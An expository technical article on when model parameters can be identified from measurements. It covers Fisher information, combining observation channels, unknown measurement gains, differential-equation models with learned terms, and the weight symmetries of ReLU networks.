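# Identifiability of learned model parameters from several observation channels

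## What a measurement can and cannot determine about a parameter

Identifiability depends on both the model and the kind of measurement. A parameter is identifiable from a measurement if only one value of it is consistent with the results the measurement would give if repeated endlessly without noise. Economists developed much of the theory while asking whether data can determine the coefficients of a system of equations, and biologists use it for models of cells and epidemics. The same question arises for learned models such as neural networks, whose parameters are numbers that training adjusts until the model fits its data. Many settings of those numbers can give the same outputs, and then the outputs alone don't determine which setting the network has. Adding a second kind of measurement, such as recording values inside the network, sometimes does.

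*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. Describing learned models requires only a few of them, and a network with two weights is enough to explain those.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two layers with one unit in each. It multiplies an input x by a weight w to get a hidden value w·x, then multiplies the hidden value by a weight v to get the output y = v·w·x. Its parameters are v = 2 and w = 3.

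An observation channel is one kind of measurement of a system. One channel of this network is its output, which an experimenter measures by choosing inputs x and recording y. The observation map is the function that takes each value of the parameters to what the channel would show, or to the probability of each possible reading if the channel is noisy. For the output, it takes the pair (v, w) to the line y = (v·w)·x, so the output depends on the two weights only through their product, which is 6 in this network.

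Two parameter settings are observationally equivalent if the observation map gives the same result for both. When only the output is observed, the settings (1, 6), (12, 0.5) and (−2, −3) are all observationally equivalent to (2, 3). They lie on the hyperbola v·w = 6. Multiplying v by a nonzero number c and dividing w by c moves a setting along this curve. This rescaling is a symmetry, a change of parameters that leaves the result of the observation map unchanged. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) uses a product of two weights as its minimal model and classes the rescaling as an architectural symmetry, one that follows from the form of the network and holds for any task. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, have the same symmetry for positive c.

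A model is identifiable, in the exact sense, if no two different parameter settings are observationally equivalent. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a primer for systems biologists, states this as the requirement that the map from parameters to data distributions be one-to-one. The two-weight network fails this requirement when only its output is observed, but the product v·w is still identifiable. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, calls a function of the parameters identifiable if it has the same value at all observationally equivalent settings, as v·w does. The weights themselves are identifiable up to a transformation, here the rescaling by c, so an experimenter who learned the true value of either weight could compute the other.

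The product of the weights is enough to predict the network's outputs, but settings with the same product can respond differently when someone intervenes on the network. If an experimenter overwrites the hidden value with 1, the network with weights (2, 3) outputs 2, and the network with weights (1, 6) outputs 1. Preston and colleagues warn more generally that parameters that are unidentifiable and unimportant in the setting where a model was fitted can become critical when the model is used to predict outside it.

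Local identifiability is weaker than exact identifiability. A setting is locally identifiable if no other setting in some neighbourhood of it is observationally equivalent, though equivalent settings may exist further away. For example, if an instrument records the size of the hidden value but not its sign, its reading and the output together leave exactly two candidates, (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and each is locally identifiable. Preston and colleagues give the example of a sum of two decaying exponentials, where the two decay rates can trade places without changing the curve. A convention, such as listing the larger rate first, removes that ambiguity without any loss, but an experimenter could not use a convention to determine whether v is 2 or 12.

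### Invisible directions and Fisher information

Near the setting (v, w) = (2, 3), at input x = 1, a small increase d in v raises the output by about 3d, and the same increase in w raises it by about 2d. The numbers 3 and 2 are the sensitivities of the output. If v rises by 2d while w falls by 3d, the effects cancel to first order, since 3·2d − 2·3d = 0. The direction (2, −3) is therefore called an invisible direction of the output channel, meaning that a small parameter change along it leaves the output unchanged to first order.

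Moving along the invisible direction leaves the output unchanged only to first order, because the line in that direction is tangent to the curve of equivalent settings. A step of one tenth along the line leads to (2.2, 2.7), where the product is 5.94. This step changes each weight by 10 per cent and the output by 1 per cent. A step half as long would change the output by a quarter as much.

Each weight on its own strongly affects the output, but this does not make it identifiable. *The underlying connections between identifiability, active subspaces, and parameter space dimension reduction* (2018) notes that a parameter is unidentifiable if the output is insensitive to it, but that a highly sensitive parameter can be unidentifiable too. This happens when a change in another parameter can undo its effect.

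Fisher information is a matrix, with one row and one column per parameter, that measures how sharply data constrain each combination of parameters. Its general definition uses the derivative of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data under given parameters. For readings with normally distributed noise of fixed size, the entry for each pair of parameters is the product of their two sensitivities divided by the noise variance, summed over all readings (Wittman, 2025, *Fisher Matrix for Beginners*). With sensitivities 3 and 2 and noise of variance 1, one output reading at x = 1 gives the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4).

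If a Fisher matrix has an inverse, the inverse contains the smallest variances that any unbiased estimate of the parameters can reach (the Cramér–Rao bound). This matrix has no inverse, since its determinant is 9·4 − 6·6 = 0. Its value is 13 along the direction (3, 2) and 0 along (2, −3). The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero information, is also the number of identifiable combinations of parameters, here one. The matrix depends only on the sensitivities at a single setting, so it does not give the formula of that combination. For example, the sum 3v + 2w and the product v·w have the same sensitivities at (2, 3). *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) raises this limitation as a reason to explore the likelihood away from one point.

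### Adding a second channel

The experimenter can also read the hidden value w·x, with its own noise of variance 1. At x = 1 this reading has sensitivity 0 to v and 1 to w, so on its own it leaves v undetermined, and its invisible direction is (1, 0). A joint fit estimates one set of parameters from both channels, and its Fisher matrix is the sum of the two channels' Fisher matrices.

| Channels | Rows of the Fisher matrix | Determinant | Invisible direction |
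|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (9, 6), (6, 4) | 0 | (2, −3) |
| Hidden value | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Both | (9, 6), (6, 5) | 9 | none |

Each channel alone has a singular matrix, one without an inverse, but the sum of the matrices is invertible. The inverse of the sum gives a variance of 1 for w and 5/9 for v. The variance of w is the same as from the hidden reading alone, because the output adds only one number to the joint fit, and the fit needs that number to determine v.

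Adding the channels' information works in general because Fisher information along any direction is never negative, so the total along a direction is zero only if every channel contributes zero there. A direction is therefore invisible to a joint fit only if it is invisible to every channel. If two channels have the same invisible direction, combining them leaves it invisible, however precise they are. Two channels with different invisible directions can together determine every direction, as here, although neither determines v alone.

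Wittman gives a simpler example, in which one process makes hot dogs and buns in pairs at a rate α and another makes hot dogs alone at a rate β. A count of hot dogs measures α + β, so it stays the same when one rate rises and the other falls by the same amount. A count of buns measures α, so the two counts together determine both rates. Because each count is linear in the rates, the rates can move by any amount in a direction that leaves the count unchanged, and that direction is the same at every setting. This is not true of the product of two weights.

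The number of channels matters less than which parameter directions they miss. Ersoy and colleagues study a model with four weights in two pairs, where each pair affects the output only through its product. Observing the first product gives a Fisher matrix of rank one, and observing the second as well raises the rank to two. The other two dimensions, which correspond to rescaling within each pair, stay undetermined no matter how often the products are measured. Determining them requires a channel that measures something the rescaling changes, such as the hidden value.

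Fisher matrices from two channels add only if the noise in one channel is independent of the noise in the other. If the two errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of v would be 1/3 instead of 5/9, and with a correlation of −0.5 it would be 7/9. Adding the matrices gives 5/9 in every case. An analyst who processes one recording in two ways and adds both results makes a worse version of this mistake by counting the same noise as new evidence.

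The channels must also measure the same parameter values. If someone records the outputs, trains the network further, and then reads the hidden value, w has changed between the two measurements. The hidden value determines only the new w, so the old pair remains as ambiguous as before.

Finally, the fit must estimate nuisance parameters, unknowns that are not themselves of interest. The properties of the measuring device are the usual example, and they can completely cancel the benefit of a second channel.

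### An unknown gain

Suppose the device that reads the hidden value multiplies it by an unknown constant gain g, so the reading is r = g·w·x. Let the true gain be 1, so that the readings are the same as before. The model now has three parameters, and the two channels determine the products v·w = 6 and g·w = 3.

Multiplying v and g by the same number c and dividing w by c leaves the products vw and gw unchanged. For example, the settings (2, 3, 1) and (4, 1.5, 2) for (v, w, g) give the same outputs and readings. The invisible direction at the true setting, (2, 3, 1), is (2, −3, 1). The one-dimensional ambiguity that the hidden reading had removed is therefore back, and it now includes the gain g. The two products and their ratio, v/g, are still identifiable. Similarly, counts of predators and prey on unknown scales don't determine the strength of their interaction.

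The Fisher matrices give the same answer if the analyst treats the gain g as an unknown nuisance parameter. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which subtracts from a channel's information about a parameter the part that a change in the nuisance parameters could imitate. For the hidden reading, the information about w is 1, the information about g is 9, and the off-diagonal entry is 3, so the adjusted information about w is 1 − 3²/9 = 0. Adding zero to the output's matrix leaves it singular. An analyst who assumed a gain of 1 without checking would have added the unadjusted 1 and reported a determinant of 9.

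The error can be large even when the nuisance parameter hides only part of the signal. Jiao and colleagues simulated noisy readings that depended on a target quantity and a nuisance quantity, and made their effects increasingly similar. The adjusted information about the target fell from 50 to 0.78, while the unadjusted figure stayed high. In the most confounded case, the squared error of the estimates was about 230 times the value predicted from the unadjusted figure, while the prediction from the adjusted figure was accurate to within a few per cent.

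Resolving an unknown gain requires separate information about it. If the experimenter can send a signal of known size through the same device, the reading gives g directly. A rough calibration also helps. Wittman includes one by adding 1 divided by the calibration's variance to the gain's own entry in the matrix. If the gain is known to within 10 per cent, that entry grows by 100, and the determinant of the three-by-three matrix rises from 0 to 900. The variance of w becomes 1.09, only slightly more than with a perfect device. Repeating the reading cannot remove the 0.09, so the standard deviation of w stays above 0.3, which is 10 per cent of its value. Wittman also points out that a forecast sometimes shows a tight constraint on the calibration factor with no prior knowledge of it, because the data determine the factor along with the other parameters. That does not happen in the two-weight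 network with one unknown gain.

### What a zero in the Fisher matrix means

If the Fisher information is zero in some direction, the measurement is insensitive to changes in that direction to first order, but it may still detect finite changes. Wittman's example is measuring the position b of the parabola y = a(x − b)². The curve is flat at its lowest point, so an infinitesimal sideways shift does not change its height there, and a reading at x = b has zero Fisher information about b. A finite shift would raise the curve at that point and change the reading.

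Jiao and colleagues tested how well a parameter can be estimated from such a weak signal. In their control case, the readings depended on a quantity x through x − sin x, which behaves like x³/6 near zero. The Fisher information at x = 0 is zero, but x is still identifiable because the function takes a different value for every x. In the simulation, the squared error of the estimate was roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of readings. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with twice as much in an ordinary problem, where the error is inversely proportional to the number of readings.

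Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions, a parameter vector is locally identifiable if and only if its information matrix is nonsingular. This theorem is the basis for using Fisher matrices to assess identifiability. Preston and colleagues state the equivalence without the conditions, but then it fails for a channel that shows θ³, which determines θ even though it has zero information at θ = 0. *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026) treats the two directions of the equivalence separately. Full rank is sufficient for local identifiability, but a deficient rank shows that a parameter is not identifiable only if the rank is also constant nearby. For θ³, the rank jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as θ leaves zero.

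The two-weight network also has such a point. When v and w are both 0, the output has no first-order sensitivity to either weight, so the Fisher matrix is zero. Moving to (0.5, 0) leaves every output unchanged, while moving to (0.5, 0.5) changes the output to 0.25·x. The Fisher matrix at (0, 0) doesn't distinguish these moves, so we need the observation map to tell which one is a real symmetry.

A nonsingular matrix establishes identifiability only within a neighbourhood of the point where it is evaluated. The instrument that loses the sign of the hidden value has the same sensitivities near w = 3 as one that keeps it, so the joint determinant is again 9, even though (−2, −3) fits just as well. A continuous ambiguity, such as an unknown scale, always makes the matrix singular, but a discrete one, such as an unknown sign, need not (*Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation*, 2017).

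### More data, and data that are good enough

More data of the same kind cannot separate observationally equivalent settings. If the experimenter records the output of the two-weight network N times, the Fisher matrix is multiplied by N and its determinant is still 0. Other inputs do not help either, because at input x the sensitivities are 3x and 2x, in the same proportion as before. Jiao and colleagues prove in two lines that two settings give the same distribution for one reading if and only if they give the same distribution for any number of independent readings. No algorithm for processing the readings can separate such settings either.

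In their simulation, a system had two hidden bits, A and B, and each reading was a noisy report of A alone. The best possible guess of A was wrong 20 per cent of the time with one reading and about 5 times in 100 million with 64 readings. The best guess of B was wrong half the time however many readings there were, and a more flexible learning algorithm did no better. When the researchers added a second source of readings that depended on B, the error rate for B also fell to about 5 in 100 million after 64 readings from that source.

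Measurements through one channel can act as separate channels, though, if they are made under different conditions. One point does not determine the slope and intercept of a line. A second measurement at the same x does not determine them either, but one at a different x does. If the two-weight network added an unknown constant b to its output, measurements at two different inputs would be enough to separate b from the product v·w. They would still leave v and w undetermined along their hyperbola, because the rescaling leaves the output unchanged at every input.

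A parameter is practically identifiable if finite, noisy data can narrow it to a useful range. Suppose the hidden reading had noise with a standard deviation of 100. The joint determinant would be 0.0009, which is above zero, so the weights would still be identifiable, but the estimate of w, whose true value is 3, would have a standard deviation of 100. Repetition does help here, since a million readings would reduce that standard deviation to 0.1. Real models can have the same problem. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reports a model of tumour growth whose Fisher matrix has full rank, but whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by a factor of about a billion. In the joint fit of the two-weight network, the factor is about 20.

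Model-fitting software rarely warns users that a parameter is unidentifiable. It still returns a value, often one determined by the penalty on large weights that is standard in training networks. Ersoy and colleagues show that for a product of two weights, a weak penalty selects the setting where both are equal. Fitted to the outputs of the network with weights 2 and 3, this method gives about 2.45 for each. The penalty also gives the fit a definite curvature along the rescaling direction, which looks like precision even though the Fisher information there remains zero. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) recommends fitting and reporting the identifiable combination instead, here v·w = 6, because intervals on the separate weights reflect only the penalty or the prior assumptions. Two laboratories using different penalties could publish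 different weights for the same network, each with narrow error bars, although their estimates of the product would agree.

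## Differential-equation models with learned parts and unknown measurement scales

Differential-equation models describe how quantities change over time, but researchers often cannot measure every quantity directly. An ecologist may count prey animals but have to infer the number of predators from droppings, tracks or recorded calls, without knowing how many of these signs one predator leaves. This is the problem of the unknown gain in the two-weight network, except that the gain can now be an unknown curve rather than a single number. Researchers increasingly use a neural network to represent such a curve, or an unknown term in the equations, and train it together with the model's ordinary parameters. A good fit doesn't show that the network has found the true curve.

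### A predator-prey model

The Lotka–Volterra model describes the numbers of prey N and predators P with two equations, dN/dt = rN − aNP and dP/dt = NP − mP. Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a is the attack rate, and m is the predators' death rate. Suppose an ecologist has a continuous and exact record of N.

Dividing the first equation by N gives the growth rate of the prey per head, g = r − aP, which the ecologist can compute from the record. The product aP is the pressure that predators put on each prey animal. Multiplying the second equation by a shows that this pressure grows at the rate (N − m) per unit of itself, so a appears nowhere except inside the product. Since aP = r − g, the two equations combine into one:

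dg/dt = (N − m)(g − r)

The prey record gives everything in this equation except r and m. The growth rate g stops changing when N = m, so m is the number of prey when g switches between rising and falling. The values of N, g and dg/dt at any moment when N ≠ m then give r. For example, if m = 1 and the record shows N = 3, g = 0.5 and dg/dt = −2, then r = 0.5 + 2/2 = 1.5. The method fails only if the populations stay constant. Then N = m and g = 0 throughout, so the record gives m but not r.

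The prey record does not determine the attack rate a. An attack rate of 0.5 with 2 predators puts the same pressure on the prey as an attack rate of 0.25 with 4 predators. The predators' growth rate per head, N − m, does not depend on how many there are, so the larger population stays twice the smaller one, the pressure stays equal, and the two prey records are the same. Browning, Chappell and colleagues (2025), in *Exact identifiability analysis for a class of partially observed near-linear stochastic differential equation models*, report the same result for a version with an unknown rate of converting prey into predators, in which the prey record fixes every parameter except the attack rate.

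### Uncalibrated predator measurements

Now suppose the ecologist also counts droppings, which depend on the number of predators through an unknown function h(P). Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, prove that *a* remains undetermined however many measurements of this kind are added. They assume that each unknown function is smooth and always rises or always falls.

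The proof multiplies P by a constant c, divides a by c, and replaces each function h(x) by h(x/c). The pressure aP is unchanged, so the prey equation still holds. Every term of the predator equation is multiplied by c, so that equation holds as well. Each reading is also unchanged, because h(cP/c) = h(P). For example, the ecologist finds 10 droppings whether 2 predators leave 5 each or 4 predators leave 2.5 each. A count of calls has its own unknown function, which can be rescaled by the same c. The same rescaling therefore leaves all these channels unchanged, so even together they can't determine the scale of P.

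Together, the extra channels still determine how many calls correspond to a given number of droppings, since that relation does not depend on c. Loman and colleagues show that the droppings would determine r and m even without prey counts, because how the readings change over time depends on both rates. But the extra channels do not reveal how many animals correspond to a given reading.

One calibrated count would fix the common scale. Suppose a team searches the area once, finds exactly 2 predators, and records 10 droppings at the same time. Any rescaled function would have to satisfy h(2/c) = h(2), and since h never takes the same value twice, c must be 1. Loman and colleagues prove this for a radioactive decay chain measured with a faulty detector, and the same algebra applies to the predators. The count determines a and calibrates all the other predator channels over their whole range,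 because the records had already determined every function except for that scale.

Sometimes a known total can replace the calibration. In the SIR model of an epidemic, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and wastewater readings may be an unknown function of the number infected. The readings determine the recovery rate, but they determine the transmission rate and the function only up to a scale factor. Knowing the population size fixes the scale, because the number infected cannot exceed it. Loman and colleagues tested this on simulated, noise-free readings from a population of 1,000, with a small neural network as the unknown function. The true transmission rate was 0.0008. With the population size known, the 20 best fits gave values between 0.0007994 and 0.0008. Without it, the fits matched the readings just as well, but the transmission rate ranged from about 0.0002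 to 0.0016. The predator-prey model has no such total, because predator numbers have no fixed upper limit.

If the measurement function is unknown, the decay rate can be unidentifiable as well as the scale. If a substance decays at rate 1 and the instrument shows its amount, the reading is e^(−t). The reading is the same if the substance decays at rate 2 and the instrument shows the square root of the amount. A suitable measurement function can make any two decay rates give the same reading in this way. The decay rate becomes identifiable if the substance is also produced at a constant rate. The amount then approaches a steady level, and near that level any smooth measurement function is almost a straight line, which leaves the speed of approach unchanged.

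### Learned terms in the equations

A neural network can also replace a term of the equations. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, start with a substance X that promotes its own production. Its equation is dX/dt = f(X) − dX, where f is an unknown function and d an unknown decay rate. Even if X is measured perfectly, the data determine only the difference f(X) − dX. Raising d from 1 to 2 and adding X to f leaves dX/dt the same for every value of X, so every trajectory is the same. The fitted value of d therefore depends on where training started or on a penalty, as with the separate weights of the two-weight network.

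A learned function can absorb the parameter of a known term when that term depends only on variables the function also receives and the parameter appears nowhere else. For an oscillator with position X, velocity V and acceleration f(X) − kX − cV, the learned function f can absorb the stiffness k but not the damping c, because it receives X and not V. If every equation adds a learned function of all the variables to a known term, the known terms may contribute nothing. Loman and colleagues show that such a model, despite looking mechanistic, can be equivalent to a neural network that replaces the equations entirely.

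Knowledge about the learned function can separate the two parts again. In a predator-prey model with learned interactions, dN/dt = rN + F(N, P) and dP/dt = G(N, P) − mP, F and G could absorb the growth and death terms unless they are required to vanish when either species is absent, as an interaction must. This condition prevents F from absorbing part of rN, because F would then be nonzero without predators. With both species measured, r, m, F and G are then all identifiable. In practice, the condition helps most if the data include times when one species is rare, since elsewhere it constrains a flexible function only weakly.

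If the ecologist measures only the prey, r remains identifiable but m, F and G do not. When the interactions were known, the prey record fixed m and left only the scale of the predator population undetermined. With learned interactions, the predator numbers can be raised to a power as well as rescaled. For example, a predator population that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 cannot be distinguished from one that goes from 1 to 4 to 16 with twice the death rate. If the same learned function appears in both equations, up to a constant factor, only the scale of the predator population is again undetermined.

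The choice of which variable to measure can matter as much as the number measured. Loman and colleagues study two variables that activate each other, with dX₁/dt = f(X₂) − cX₁ and dX₂/dt = X₁ − dX₂, where the function f and the constants c and d are unknown. Measuring only X₂ determines c + d and f(X₂) − cd·X₂, but not f, c or d separately. For example, if the true values are c = 0.8 and d = 0.3, then c = 0.6 and d = 0.5 fit equally well when 0.06·X₂ is added to f. Measuring only X₁ determines all three unknowns, provided that f is not a straight line and has a local inverse. In simulations, fits to either variable alone closely matched the measured data, but fits to X₂ alone recovered a wide range of functions f and predicted the wrong course for X₁.

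### Separate and simultaneous measurements

Some experiments can measure only one variable at a time, for instance because a laboratory has a single fluorescent marker. Browning and colleagues analyse this case for two variables, x and y, that fluctuate around fixed means. The model's nine parameters are the two means, four rates that describe how fast each variable returns to its mean and how strongly it affects the other, and three values that describe the size and correlation of the random shocks. Unlimited data on x alone determine five combinations of these parameters. Unlimited data on x from one experiment and y from another determine eight, which leaves a curve of parameter values that fit both records perfectly. The two records determine only two combinations of the four rates and no individual rate.

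In the simplest case, two uncoupled variables, x and y, return to their means at rate 1 and receive shocks of variance 1. Each variable alone behaves the same whether the shocks to x and y are independent or have a correlation of 0.6, so experiments that measure x and y separately cannot reveal the correlation. Such experiments also cannot distinguish two variables that raise each other from two that suppress each other equally strongly. Flipping one variable about its mean converts one case into the other, and random fluctuations of this kind have the same statistics when flipped.

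Simultaneous measurement adds the covariance between x and y, including the covariance between x now and y later. In the uncoupled example, the covariance at a single moment is 0 if the shocks are independent and 0.3 if their correlation is 0.6. Browning and colleagues give another pair of settings for which the separate records agree but the covariance across time differs. They do not state whether simultaneous measurement determines all nine parameters, but their formulas imply that it does in ordinary cases. Let Σ be the two-by-two matrix of covariances at a single moment and A the matrix of return and coupling rates. The covariances at a time lag τ are e^(−Aτ)Σ, which initially change at the rate −AΣ. The joint record gives both Σ and this rate, and multiplying the rate on the right by −Σ⁻¹ gives A. The covariance matrix of the shocks is then AΣ + ΣAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns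 exchanged, and the averages give the two means. The argument requires that x receives some noise of its own and that Σ has an inverse.

A similar gap arises when researchers record brain wiring in one animal and brain activity in another. An intervention can supply part of the missing information with one marker. If the experimenter sets x to a chosen value, independently of y, and measures only x as it returns, the data determine the return rate of each variable and the product of the two couplings.

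### Second observables in models of disease and drugs

Parameters that cannot be identified from one complete record can remain unidentifiable when a second is added. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* tabulates twelve combinations of a model and a set of measurements, all with unknown starting values. Three of the models are listed both with one channel and with a second added.

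| Model | First channel | Second channel | What the second channel adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus inside a host | Viral load | Uninfected target cells | Supply rate of target cells, production rate of virus | Clearance rate of virus and death rate of infected cells can trade values |
| Waterborne disease | New cases | Pathogen concentration in the water | Shedding rate | Recovery rate and decay rate of the pathogen can trade values, which leaves two candidates for the waterborne transmission rate |
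| Epidemic with hospital care | Hospital admissions | New cases | Transmission, recovery and hospitalisation rates narrow from a continuum to two candidates each | Two candidates for the rate of becoming infectious; discharge rate unknown |

The virus model shows why only some parameters benefit. The viral load stays the same if the numbers of target cells and infected cells and the supply of target cells all double while each infected cell produces half as much virus. Counting target cells fixes this scale, and so does a single known count at the start, much as one census did for the predators.

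New infections affect the viral load through two stages, the death of infected cells and the clearance of virus, and swapping the two rates gives the same result. Counting uninfected cells doesn't show which rate belongs to which stage. Outside knowledge of which process is faster can settle this, because only two possible assignments remain. For HIV, the tutorial cites estimates of about 0.3 days for the average life of a virus particle in plasma and 2.2 days for a productively infected cell, so clearance is faster.

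Such an exchange can change the conclusions drawn from a model. The tutorial simulates the waterborne disease with a recovery rate of 0.5 and a pathogen decay rate of 0.25, then swaps the two values and adjusts the other quantities to match. The curves of new cases agree to about 13 decimal places, but the number of people currently infected differs by up to 9 per cent of the population. Measuring that number instead of new cases distinguishes the two rates. In the hospital model, the discharge rate affects neither admissions nor new cases, so only a record of occupied beds determines it.

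Changing the conditions of an experiment can also distinguish two parameters that could otherwise be swapped without changing the predictions. In a drug model with a known dose, measurements in the tissue determine the sum and the product of two rates, elimination from the body and return from the tissue to the blood. If the sum is 3 and the product is 2, the rates are 1 and 2, but either could be the elimination rate. Repeating the experiment under the same conditions gives the same sum and product, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the experimenter adds an inhibitor that slows elimination but doesn't affect return, the sum might fall to 2.5 and the product to 1, which makes the rates 0.5 and 2. The return rate is the one that stayed at 2, so the elimination rate was 1 before the inhibitor was added.

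## The weights of a ReLU network

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input x, weight w and bias b, its value is max(0, wx + b). The output layer takes weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values and adds biases, but leaves negative results as they are.

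Even if an experimenter can choose any input and record the output exactly, two kinds of change to the weights can't be detected. Reordering swaps hidden units within a layer, together with all their connections. Positive rescaling, which is the symmetry of the two-weight network limited to positive factors, multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 2·max(0, 3x − 3) and 1·max(0, 6x − 6) are the same function, which is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 6. The weights of a ReLU network therefore count as identifiable if all other weights that produce the same input-output function differ from them only by reordering and positive rescaling.

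### What the output determines

The graph of a ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces that meet along folds. A unit in the first hidden layer folds the output where its weighted sum crosses zero. With two inputs, this fold is a straight line. A unit in the second hidden layer also folds the output, but along a line that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer fold, because the first-layer unit's contribution to the sum starts or stops there. The bends show which fold belongs to the later layer, and the change in direction depends on the weight between the two units. *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) uses this geometry to reconstruct weights from the output.

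The reconstruction works if every fold is visible in the output and the folds of any two units in adjacent layers cross. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that such weights exist whenever the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units. Rolnick and Kording had compared such weights only with others that meet the same conditions, which left open whether weights that violate the conditions could give the same function. Grillo and Montúfar rule this out for an open set of weights, meaning some setting of the weights and all settings sufficiently close to it. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, so the result does not imply that most weights are identifiable.

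If a hidden layer has only one unit, later layers depend only on that unit's output, and their folds cannot cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures of this kind have no identifiable weights. In any architecture, special weights can also make it ambiguous which layer a fold comes from. The function min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) has three folds that meet at one point. For each fold, Grillo and Montúfar give a network in which that fold comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

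Grillo and Montúfar's theorem also gives the number of visible dimensions, which they call the functional dimension. This is the largest number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the outputs, or equivalently the highest rank that the output channel's Fisher matrix can reach. Each hidden unit has a scale factor that can vary continuously without changing the function, which removes one dimension. Reordering the units removes none, because it gives separate parameter settings rather than a continuous curve of them. The functional dimension is therefore at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, and Grillo and Montúfar show that every architecture covered by the theorem reaches this limit. For example, a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs has 89,610 parameters and 200 hidden units, so it has 89,410 visible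 dimensions.

### Unidentifiable networks without spare units

Spare units always make weights ambiguous. If two units both compute max(0, x) and the output multiplies them by 1 and 2, only the sum of the two output weights matters, so a single unit with an output weight of 3 could replace both. In *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which a network of sigmoidal units with no removable unit has unique weights, up to simple symmetries. A sigmoidal unit's value is a smooth S-shaped function of its weighted sum.

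A ReLU network with no removable units can still have weights that are not identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. Let y₁ and y₂ be the values of two first-layer units, which are never negative. Suppose two second-layer units compute 2y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 2y₂, and the network outputs both values. Since all these weights are positive, the ReLU never changes either sum. The first unit could instead compute 3y₁ + 3y₂, and the output layer could subtract the second unit's value, y₁ + 2y₂, to recover 2y₁ + y₂. The outputs would be the same, but the new weights would not be a reordering or rescaling of the old ones. Neither unit is removable, because with a single unit in that layer the two outputs could vary only along a straight line.

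Many other mixtures of the two units work too, as long as the incoming weights stay positive. A mixture has four free numbers, and two of them only rescale the units, so at least two further dimensions become unidentifiable. Grillo and Montúfar prove that open sets of such weights exist if the network has at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer, and at least four in the last hidden layer. The same architectures also have open sets of identifiable weights, so the architecture alone does not determine identifiability.

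### A fold that the next layer hides

A later layer can also hide the point where an earlier unit switches on. Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, first-layer units y₁ = max(0, x₁ − 1) and y₂ = max(0, x₂), and a single second-layer unit max(0, y₁ − y₂ − 2), whose value is the output. The output is positive only if y₁ exceeds 2, so near x₁ = 1, where y₁ switches on, it is zero on both sides and has no fold.

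The experimenter therefore cannot tell where y₁ switches on. If it switched on at 0 instead of 1 and the second-layer bias were −3 instead of −2, the output would still be max(0, x₁ − 3 − max(0, x₂)) for every input. The switching point could be any number up to 3, as long as the second-layer bias changes to match.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes how, in a network with two hidden layers and an output layer, the second layer can hide a first-layer unit's fold. This happens if every second-layer unit gives that unit a positive weight, gives no other first-layer unit a positive weight, and has no positive bias. Each second-layer unit can then be active only where that first-layer unit is active.

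If the second layer has only one unit, even the direction of the hidden fold is undetermined. In the example, replacing the first-layer units with max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) and max(0, −x₂) gives the same output with no change to the second layer. At the input (10, 4), the original units have the values 9 and 4, the new ones have the values 5 and 0, and the output is 3 in both cases. If there are at least two second-layer units and no more first-layer units than inputs, the direction is identifiable except for a negligible set of special weights, and only the position remains undetermined.

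Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give a complete test that uses only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. It applies to networks whose first hidden layer has at least two units but no more units than there are inputs. Again leaving aside special weights, a network is unidentifiable exactly when the second layer hides a fold or some second-layer unit's weights and bias are all negative or all positive. Since the second layer's inputs are never negative, a unit with all negative values never switches on, and one with all positive values is always on. Even one always-active unit creates an ambiguity, because the output bias can absorb its bias.

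The test can be used to calculate how often the weights are identifiable if each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. With two units in each hidden layer, 34 of the 64 sign patterns pass (53 per cent). With ten units in each, about 99 per cent do. With ten units in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, the share falls to about 38 per cent, because it is more likely that at least one of the 1,000 is always on or always off. Training does not produce random signs, so the share among trained networks may be quite different.

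Deeper networks have no comparable test. Checking each pair of adjacent layers would not be enough, because Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three consecutive layers in which each adjacent pair is identifiable by itself but the three together are not.

### Gradients and activations as further channels

Some systems explain their predictions by reporting input gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. An experimenter who can choose inputs freely can compute these rates from outputs. For 2·max(0, 3x − 3), the output is 6 at x = 2 and 6.6 at x = 2.1, so the slope is 6. Any two weight settings that compute the same function have the same input gradients, so the gradients leave the rescaling, the always-active mixtures and the hidden fold as ambiguous as before.

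The same holds for any channel whose noise-free readings an observer could compute from another channel. Adding such a channel can improve precision or reduce the number of measurements needed, but it cannot distinguish parameter settings that are observationally equivalent under the other channel.

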